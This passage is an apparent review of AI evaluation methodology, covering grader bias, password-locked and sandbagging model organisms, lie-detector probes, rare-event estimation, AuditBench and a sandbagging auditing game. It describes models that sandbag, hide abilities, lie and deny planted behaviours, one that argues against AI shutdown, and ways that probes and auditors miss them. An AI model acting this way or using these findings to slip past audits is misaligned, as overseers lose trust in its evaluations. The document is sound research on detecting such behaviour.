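Even if methods give different percentages, a buyer can still choose the safest model as long as every method puts the models in the same order. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, arguing that a score of 0.85 matters less than whether a model is in the top tenth of those tested, since companies usually pick from a list of approved models.

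A grader can get the percentages wrong and still preserve the models' expected order if its detection rate and false-positive rate are the same for every model and the detection rate is higher, because a higher true rate then always produces a higher expected reading. If the method's errors differ between models, the order is reliable only when the models are far enough apart. Suppose that changing the method shifts each model's reading by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two models 5 points apart would then swap places about 24% of the time, and two models 15 points apart about 2% of the time.

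Berrayana and colleagues tested whether three common methods of measuring social bias rank five older models similarly. The first was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. In the second, a language model graded the answers to loaded questions, such as why a certain nationality is rude. The third compared how positive a model's language was when only the nationality or gender in a prompt changed. The researchers used the same nationalities in all three methods and similar numbers of prompts in the second and third, so that differences in coverage would not explain the results.

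The rankings still differed. For prejudice about nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the language-model grader and third on positive language. For prejudice about gender, Flan-T5-XL came first with the grader and last on positive language.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Llama 3.1 8B often replied that a question was not answerable, which BBQ counts as wrong when the passage contains the answer. In one example, the passage says that a British guest was rude at a party, and the question is who is rude. Excessive caution lowers a model's score on BBQ, but it can help with the other two methods. Gringras found a similar pattern when a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answers. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on the other questions. A ranking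 on BBQ therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark includes.

The grader was inconsistent as well. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5-XL answered "They are competitive" and scored 7 out of 10, which passed as unbiased. A Llama model gave a longer answer about historical and social causes and scored 5, which failed. Berrayana and colleagues suspect the grader reacted to the word "obsession" in the longer answer. The grader was also one of the five models being ranked.

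This is weak evidence about how often rankings fail in general, because the study has only five models, no error bars and no measure of how far the rankings agree, and some of the models may have been too close together to rank. It still counts against choosing a model by its rank on a single social-bias benchmark, which is a problem for the study's recommendation.

Gringras's results are more mixed. Five models form ten pairs, and two unrelated rankings would put about five of those pairs in opposite orders. On the sycophancy test, changing from listed options to free answers reversed two pairs, and adding the map-reduce scaffold reversed three. Some of these reversals are too large to dismiss as noise. For example, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points with listed options but trailed it by 15 with free answers. Others may be chance, since four of the five models were within 4 points of each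 other under map-reduce. The choice of questions also mattered, since Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 on the larger set of 500 questions even with listed options and no scaffold.

The top and bottom of a ranking seem to change less than the middle. Llama 4 was the most sycophantic model in both formats and with every scaffold, though by only 0.6 points with map-reduce. Over all four benchmarks, Opus 4.6 had the highest safety rate of the five models with every scaffold. Its lead over the runner-up shrank from 11.8 points without a scaffold to 1.8 with map-reduce. The runner-up also changed, from GPT-5.2 to Llama 4, which was last without a scaffold.

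A ranking also doesn't help with every decision. A developer whose limit is a harmful rate of 5% needs to know the rate itself, because a model can rank first even when every model in the group exceeds the limit. A government institute that tests one model before its release may have nothing to rank it against.

When only a ranking is needed, Fogliato and colleagues suggest comparing the gap between two models with the change produced by other reasonable methods, and not treating the gap as decisive if it is smaller than that change. In their deception test, GPT-5.5 leads Grok 4.3 by 32 points with GPT-5.5 as the grader and by 13 with Opus 4.7, but trails by 2 with Grok 4.3. The evidence still favours GPT-5.5, because a plain rerun could produce a 2-point deficit and Grok 4.3 passes almost everything it grades. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differ by 18 points in one direction with one grader and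 by 17 in the other direction with another. Adding more conversations would not settle that comparison, because the graders score the same conversations differently.

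## Where does a true value to measure bias against come from?

Comparing two or three methods with one another can't reveal a bias they all share. In the deception test, for instance, all three graders could have missed the same kind of deception.

*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a stable consensus can be from the truth. The data come from a technology company that checks computer-generated 3D objects for defects. Three annotators from a pool of ten judged each object, and their majority vote put the defect rate at 11.0%, with a standard deviation of only 1.9 percentage points. The reference value, from a trained expert's labels, was about 24%. Dawid and Skene's (1979) statistical method, which infers each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement, gave 12.0%.

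Ruan and colleagues prove that without some expert labels, neither approach is certain to reach the truth, even with unlimited data. One reason is that the same verdicts can have more than one explanation. Suppose 30% of answers are harmful, and each grader independently catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The graders would produce the same pattern of verdicts if 70% of answers were harmful and each grader caught 20% of those and wrongly flagged 90% of the rest. An evaluator would normally dismiss the second explanation because it makes the graders worse than chance. But some annotators in this pool had agreement rates below 40%, so an evaluator can't always rule out bad graders.

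To measure bias, an evaluator needs a reference value from outside the methods under test. Experts can supply one by labelling a sample of the answers, and researchers can create one by training a model to have a known property.

### Correcting many automatic scores with a few expert labels

Suppose an automatic grader flags 15.0% of 10,000 answers as harmful. An expert then labels a separate random sample of 400 of the same model's answers, which the grader has also scored.

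| | Expert: harmful | Expert: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 44 | 12 | 56 |
| Grader passes | 4 | 340 | 344 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The expert would add 4 answers to the grader's count and remove 12, so the average correction is −8/400, or −2.0 points. The evaluator applies this to the large sample:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \text{automatic rate} + \text{average of (expert − grader)} = 15.0 - 2.0 = 13.0\%$$

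*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this correction prediction-powered inference and proves that it is unbiased for samples of any size. Unlike the grader-error formula in the previous section, the correction doesn't require separate estimates of the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

The uncertainty has two parts. The automatic rate has a standard error of 0.36 points. The correction is a paired difference between grader and expert, so its variance follows Wang's shortcut for disagreements:

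$$\frac{0.03 + 0.01 - 0.02^2}{400} = 0.000099$$

The standard error is 1.0 points for the correction and 1.1 points for the corrected rate. The 400 expert labels alone would give a rate of 12.0% with a standard error of 1.6 points. To match the corrected rate's precision with expert labels alone, the expert would have to label about 950 answers.

That gain depends on how often the grader agrees with the expert. If they disagreed on 10% of answers instead of 4%, with the same average correction, the standard error would be 1.6 points. The 10,000 automatic scores would then add almost no precision to the estimate from the expert's 400.

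Reversing the sign of the correction also gives an estimate of the grader's bias. Here the grader scores an estimated 2.0 points too high, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 4 points, so 400 labels are barely enough to show that it is biased. Estimating the bias to within one point either way would take about 1,500 labels.

The expert has to label a random sample of the answers. Labeling only the answers on which two graders disagree would miss every mistake that both graders made. As with the grader-error formula, the evaluator needs a separate sample for each model.

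### What HERO adds

When an evaluation round has no expert labels of its own, HERO uses labels from earlier rounds. It estimates each annotator's detection rate and false-positive rate from the data in those earlier rounds, including items that no expert labelled. It then finds the defect rate that best explains the annotators' verdicts on the new items.

A second step adjusts for luck in the choice of new items. If a feature associated with defects is more common in the new sample than in the old data, HERO lowers its estimate. In the defect test, that feature was GPT-5's verdict on each object. Bias here is relative to the 24% reference, and total error combines bias and scatter.

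| Method | Average estimate (%) | Bias (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.0 | −13.0 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| Dawid–Skene, no expert labels | 12.0 | −12.0 | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Error rates from expert-labelled items only | 6.9 | −17.1 | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| HERO, first step | 30.2 | +6.2 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| HERO, both steps | 28.8 | +4.8 | 6.4 | 8.0 |

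HERO has the smallest total error, although its estimates scatter more than three times as widely as the majority vote's. It also uses the unlabelled items because an expert labelled only a tenth of the 532 objects. That leaves about 16 checked verdicts per annotator, which is too few to estimate two error rates, as the third row shows.

The reference value is uncertain too. If it was estimated from the same tenth of the objects, its standard error is about 6 points, so HERO's remaining bias of 4.8 points could be due to chance. The majority vote's 13-point bias is less likely to be due to chance.

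HERO assumes that an annotator's error rates stay the same between rounds and that annotators make mistakes independently. Both assumptions are doubtful for language-model graders, for reasons given in earlier sections. In the second step, if a new generator really does produce more defects, GPT-5 will flag more of its objects, and the adjustment may remove part of the real increase. In a second test, on safety, Ruan and colleagues used the words of the prompts instead, which avoids this problem as long as the mix of prompts doesn't change.

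### When the expert labels are wrong

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human labels are an unreliable gold standard, partly because annotators have biases of their own, such as deferring to apparent authority. Collecting more labels doesn't remove these biases. For example, if the true harmful rate is 15% and the experts miss a fifth of harmful answers, their labels will give a rate of 12%. A perfect grader will then appear to overestimate the rate by 3 points, and correcting its results to match the labels will change the right value to the wrong one.

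Even answer keys for factual questions can be unreliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a language model without the usual refusals check WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The model flagged 20% of questions as having the wrong answer marked correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate. If the checker is right, a model that never chose a wrong answer would score at most about 78%.

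An earlier dataset used WMDP to label lies. An incorrect answer counted as a lie if the model gave it when the wording suggested harm but answered the same question correctly under neutral wordings. Cooney and colleagues' checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the supposedly honest answers. If a third of the supposed lies were honest, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss a third of the lies in the dataset.

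Comparing labels from two experts who work separately, without seeing the automatic scores, can reveal careless mistakes but not a misunderstanding the experts share. For some estimands, a shared misunderstanding doesn't matter. If an evaluator defines "harmful" as whatever a named panel would judge harmful under written rules, the panel's verdict is correct by definition. But a panel can't settle whether a model is lying or could have answered better than it did.

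### Password-locked models

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when misaligned behaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know the ground truth and have trouble controlling for other influences. Many therefore use model organisms, models they have trained to have a known property.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used an influential early design to test whether evaluators can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. The researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding test, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor answers of Pythia-1B when the password was missing.

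The score with the password serves as the reference value. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems with the password and 10% without it. An evaluator who doesn't know the password tries an elicitation method, and the model then solves 52%. As a measure of the model's ability, this method has a bias of −8 points.

Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. One good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the hidden ability in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

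The shortfalls were larger in three situations:

- On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, high-quality demonstrations never brought the model up to its score with the password, probably because it could not imitate them well.
- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced better results than Llama 7B's own, but often far below the password score. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
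- With no demonstrations, the evaluators could only reward correct answers. This worked for coding, but it worked less well for mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

If a model's lock is too easily undone, an elicitation method can look better than it is. To check for this, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own answers, which contain no sign of the hidden ability. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. An evaluator should therefore compare each method with such a dummy treatment, as well as with the score before treatment.

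Researchers soon applied the design to other questions. In a 2025 auditing game, one team trained sandbagging models for another to find, and AuditBench (2026) supplied 56 models with hidden behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour, and the training examples included 28 password-locked models.

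### Checking that the planted property is there

A planted property is a usable reference only if the planting worked. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends measuring how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger. If a model is supposed to insert errors only when a prompt mentions a certain company, but inserts them in 90% of prompts with the name and 85% of those without, it has learned the behaviour but not the trigger.

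Lying is harder to verify because it depends on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to repeat the sentence automatically. A lie detector that finds no lie would be right in both cases, but an evaluator who had labelled the claim a lie would count a miss.

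Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence of such beliefs in most of them. For the password-locked models, the auditing game and AuditBench, the makers had checked only the models' behaviour. The survey therefore casts doubt on lie-detection results from these models, but not on the elicitation results above, which depend only on scores.

Cooney and colleagues then built 13 organisms from two versions of Qwen, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One type deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, and others secretly assume the user is a woman or a man. All were trained to deny this when asked. The researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, and checked two of the types on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating into French, where the grammar depends on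 the speaker's gender. The organisms built on the newer Qwen acted on the assumed gender in 78% of such cases, and those built on the older one in 60%. The organisms trained to do badly on mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems.

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't use the written reasoning. The Apollo probe measures the model's internal activity while it answers, and the Did-You-Lie probe measures it while the model replies to the question "did you lie?". The third detector uses the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that the detector correctly labels as honest, so guessing gives 0.50.

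| Detector | Lying on instruction, general facts | Lying on instruction, user's gender | Trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Every detector did much worse on the trained organisms than on models instructed to lie about general facts. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also failed when a model kept the gender secret on instruction (middle column), so this kind of lie was enough to make them fail even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe still worked in that case, so its decline on the trained organisms is probably due to the training.

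A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues caution that this score is partly an artefact, because they had selected responses in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Tests of lie detectors generally face this difficulty, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

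### Negative controls

An evaluator also needs models known not to have the property. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, such as whether they had been trained to underperform on certain evaluations. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 3 of the 11 questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 6. Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss made no false confessions.

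Many model organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, so a confession from one of them is weak evidence that a method has found the planted property. One of the auditing game's sandbaggers correctly said that it strategically underperformed, but it also falsely claimed that it had been trained to attack humanity. If it had been asked only questions whose true answer was yes, its confession would have counted as a success.

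With Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, 33.0% of responses from two sandbagging models in the auditing game contained a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% from AuditBench models that had other hidden faults. They had no benign models built on Llama 70B to use as controls, and they acknowledge that they can't conclude that the add-on detects sandbagging. It may be reacting to some incidental feature that the two sandbagging models share with its training examples. Many of the claims copied the form of those examples, describing passwords and topics that had nothing to do with what the two models did. The comparison also includes only two sandbagging models, and collecting more responses from them would not show how much the rate varies between models.

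A better control is trained in the same way as the organism but without the fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five organisms with a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. For instance, one organism argues against shutting down AI systems, and its control answers the same questions without doing so. If a method flags both models in a pair, it is probably detecting the fine-tuning or the subject matter.

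Negative cases also determine where a detector's threshold should be, and a mistake in setting it can inflate the detection rate. The original study of the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual words pooled from all the honest answers, instead of one average score per answer. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate in one test from 96% to 73.2%.

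### Are planted cases like natural ones?

The main objection to planted cases is that a method's error on them may differ from its error on faults that arise naturally. There are two reasons to expect planted faults to be easier to find. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model may follow one simple rule, while a model that hides an ability without being trained to might do so for more complicated reasons. Their models had also just been trained to do the task well, which may have made the ability easier to elicit.

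They tested part of this objection with small models on an artificial task. Some models learned the task first and acquired the lock through fine-tuning, while others had the lock from the start of their training. Unlocking the second group to the same extent took two to four times as much data. Elicitation still worked on both groups, but an evaluator who had studied only the fine-tuned locks would have underestimated how much data the second group needed.

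Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, and a model whose fault arose by accident may not have had such training. A lie detector will also seem to fail on a model organism that holds no hidden belief, even if it would work on a model that really was lying.

The results in the lie-detector table suggest that how lies are planted matters, but they don't indicate in which direction natural lies would differ. The Apollo probe was slightly better than the Did-You-Lie probe on instructed lies about general facts, and clearly worse on the trained organisms, so an evaluator who used only one kind of planted lie would have chosen a different detector from one who used only the other. Cooney and colleagues warn that natural lying could emerge at any stage of training and look different inside the model. Their organisms all came from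 one training procedure and two closely related models.

Researchers can't settle the question directly because they have few confirmed natural cases to compare with. Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural failures to elicit an ability, and Cooney and colleagues say there are no examples of the case that matters most, a highly capable misaligned model that lies strategically.

A bias measured on planted cases is therefore known only for those cases. In the password example, the method's score was 8 points too low, but an evaluator can't correct an ordinary model's score by adding 8 points, because nobody knows whether that model is hiding anything, or how. Even if a method finds every planted fault, that doesn't justify 95% confidence that an ordinary model has no faults.

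Failures on planted cases support a firmer conclusion. If a method misses a planted fault that researchers have verified by other means, a clean result from that method can't rule out faults of that kind, though the failure doesn't show how common they are. Planting the same fault in several ways, such as by instruction, by fine-tuning and from the start of training, would at least show how much the measured bias depends on how the fault was planted. If the bias varies by 20 points across these cases, the evaluator has no basis for expecting the bias on a natural case to fall within a narrower range.

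## How small or rare a problem can a method detect?

Suppose an evaluator tests a checkpoint with 300 prompts and finds no harmful answers. The true rate may not be zero, because a checkpoint with a harmful rate of 1% has a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers in 300 independent trials. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound is

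$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An evaluation can also easily miss a rare behaviour completely. A behaviour that occurs in 1 trial out of 1,000 on average has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 trials, because 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> = 0.63.

| Trials | Upper bound if none fail (%) | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 26 |
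| 1,000 | 0.30 | 63 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 95 |

Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes far more trials than seeing it once. The relative standard error of a count is roughly one over the square root of the count, so an evaluator who wants to know the rate to within 20% either way (two standard errors) needs to see the behaviour about 100 times. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 trials, that takes about 100,000 trials.

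These figures assume independent trials and a grader that never misses a harmful answer. If the 300 trials were ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and whether an answer was harmful depended entirely on the prompt, the evaluator would have only 30 independent trials and the bound would rise to 9.5%. If the evaluator used 300 separate prompts but the grader caught only 60% of harmful answers, the bound would be 1.7%.

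A 1% bound is weak for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that language models receive billions of queries a day. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries will average a thousand harmful answers per billion. Bounding the rate at one in a million by direct testing would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

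### Estimating rates too low to count

Angell and colleagues measured how much an evaluation can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. For each request, each model produced one answer at temperature 0 and 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0, and an automatic grader scored them all.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt (%) | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 (%) |
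|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The number of attempts per request can change which model looks safer. At first, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after 1,000 attempts it had given them to more.

With so many attempts, even a very accurate grader's mistakes could produce these results. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's result of 17.9% suggests that the grader was more accurate than this, since a false-positive rate above about 1 in 50,000, spread evenly over the requests, would have produced a higher figure. But the grader may have made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

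Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and give each harmful answer a weight that undoes the change. If *P*(*x*) is the chance of answer *x* under the original model, *Q*(*x*) is its chance under the altered one, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, the estimate from *k* answers is

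$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so half the time, with each harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as before. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000 of an answer, so the estimated rate for the original model is (250/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be only a 5% chance that even one was harmful.

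In practice the ratio varies from answer to answer. If the original model favours a kind of harmful answer that the altered model seldom gives, most samples will contain no answers of that kind and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the altered model with the original. For most requests, 1,000 answers from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. That check can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, because at such low rates 10,000 answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

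A precise estimate of how often a model answers one request harmfully may not apply to a slightly different request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how rare dangerous prompts are. Red-teaming programs deliberately search for prompts that make a model fail, so their success rate doesn't show how common those prompts are. The paper's method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies the probabilities. For example, if 10% of prompts produce an answer of over 1,000 words, 10% of those produce over 3,000, and 20% of those produce over 8,000, the chance of an answer of over 8,000 words is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. At each stage, the method makes small changes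 to the prompts that passed the previous one, so it doesn't have to start again from ordinary prompts.

Eshra and colleagues applied this method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. The method depends on a score that rises gradually, as length does. It would not help with a behaviour that appears only after an exact phrase, because the answers would not show that a prompt was getting closer to that phrase. The prompts are also artificial, assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use.

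Evaluators comparing rare-event methods must also decide how to score an estimate of exactly zero, which has infinite error on a logarithmic scale if the true rate is above zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes an error measure that stays finite in this case and can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently.

### Failing to trigger and failing to recognise

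A method can miss a behaviour because the model never showed it during the test, or because the method failed to recognise it. Suppose a behaviour occurs on 1% of prompts and an evaluator uses 100 prompts. The model will show the behaviour at least once 63% of the time. If the grader recognises only half of the occurrences, the method will find the behaviour 39% of the time. Either doubling the number of prompts or using a perfect grader would raise this to 63%.

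More prompts don't help if none of them contains the trigger. A model that flatters only people who work at a certain company will pass 10,000 ordinary prompts, but the 3/*n* bound from that test won't apply to conversations with the company's staff. From the clean result alone, an evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the behaviour, the prompts didn't trigger it, or the method didn't recognise it. To separate these explanations, researchers need models in which they already know whether the behaviour exists and what triggers it.

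### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the 56 models in *AuditBench* by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and others argue against AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

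The researchers trained each behaviour into the models using either example conversations that showed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. A lighter form of this training used only examples of good concealment, and a stronger form also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under test in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them captured the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per model.

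Three of the tools make the model do something other than answer as an assistant. In text completion, it continues raw text; in user sampling, it writes the user's next message; and in prefilling, it continues a reply the agent has begun. In the scaffolded versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results.

| Tools available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour (%) |
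|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Chat alone | 35.5 |
| Chat and one of the three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0 |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9 |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3 |

Petri is an automated auditor that holds many test conversations with a model. The agent could read the 50 conversations that Petri scored as most worrying. Honesty steering changes the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest.

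The standard error for chat alone would be 1.6 points if all 896 runs were independent, and 6.4 points if the 16 runs on each model always gave the same result. The true standard error is probably between the two. A 1-point difference between two tools is therefore not evidence that one is better, while the 22.5-point lead of scaffolded text completion is much harder to attribute to chance. The tools may do a little worse on new models, since Sheshadri and colleagues tuned them on 12 of the 56 models.

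Which tools work best depends heavily on how the researchers trained the models. On document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the lighter secrecy training and 82.6% after the stronger. It may have done well because the training documents were also raw text. On conversation-trained models with the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. The five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity scored an average of 6.7 points above chat alone on document-trained models with the lighter secrecy training, but 3.5 to 3.8 points below it on models with the stronger training.

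Which tool works best depends on how the researchers planted the fault, as with the planted lies in the previous section. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on models trained in several ways.

The best tool also varies between behaviours. With Petri transcripts, the agent found that a model deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a model's excessive concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. The average loss of 4.6 points therefore includes both a large gain and a large loss. Petri's conversations run over many turns, which helps with deference, but most of its scenarios involve sabotage and so don't bring up animals.

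The results for single models are less precise because they come from only 16 runs. If a tool never finds a behaviour in 16 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 17%.

Some of the gains clearly came from triggering behaviours more reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues report that with chat alone, the agent often never saw behaviours such as the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages as the user and often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such people, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

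### When a useful tool doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. In one of these tests, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's output pointed to it. Some tools that did well in such tests did little to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because the agent underuses the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never used it. When offered this version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably found.

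Tools can also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these runs, it pursued ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never considered otherwise. With honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. On document-trained models with the lighter secrecy training, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points.

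Good evidence doesn't help if the agent misreads it. One model's planted behaviour was to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In the standalone test, the judge already knows the answer and only has to match the evidence to it, while the agent has to work out the answer itself. The standalone test therefore mostly measures whether a tool finds useful evidence, and the agent's success rate measures whether the whole method works with that agent. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

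### Ten guesses and no innocent models

The 58.0% detection rate on AuditBench has no matching false-positive rate, because the benchmark doesn't measure false positives. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told this. A run succeeds if any one of the agent's ten guesses is right, with no penalty for wrong guesses.

Some successes may also be luck. If each guess had a 1% chance of matching the planted behaviour by accident, almost 10% of runs would succeed without any evidence. The true chance may be lower, because the judge has to reject vague guesses. Researchers could estimate this chance without new runs by scoring each set of guesses against the 13 behaviours the model doesn't have.

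To measure how often the agent reports a fault in a model that has none, researchers would need negative controls, as in the previous section, and would have to let the agent report finding nothing. They would also have to decide what counts as fault-free. Llama 3.3 has quirks of its own, so a guess that the benchmark counts as wrong may describe a real fault.

Planting a fault in a model can also introduce unintended ones. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from an earlier set of models and found that in about 20% of them, the model finished its own message and then wrote the user's next one. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stronger secrecy training, and an error in the training data caused the problem. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

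### The sandbagging auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that did include harmless models. A red team supplied five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were decoys. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained any of the models. Some of the models also had distracting behaviours, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, so odd behaviour alone did not show that a model was sandbagging.

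The red team had to prove that each sandbagger was hiding some ability. With its ability unlocked, the model had to score at least 10 points higher on some test, and the gap had to be repeatable and significant by McNemar's test on 100 questions. A gap of exactly 10 points passes only if the two runs disagree on no more than 26 questions. The decoys could score at most 5 points below the models they were made from. The game therefore did not test whether the blue team could detect a model that hides only 3 or 4 points of its ability.

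In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes like those in the previous section. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger. An answer counted as correct if this probability was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a decoy.

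| Model | Truth | Phase 1 (%) | Phase 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Decoy | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Decoy | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Decoy | 95 | 95 |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase it was confident that only Cedar was fit for release. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, so the first-phase result doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing, but it is no evidence that they were better.

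Cedar made the kinds of mistakes that an ordinary weaker model makes, so its transcripts contained nothing suspicious. The deception probes gave higher readings on Cedar in many tests, but the blue team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives. As in AuditBench, a tool produced useful evidence that the investigators failed to use.

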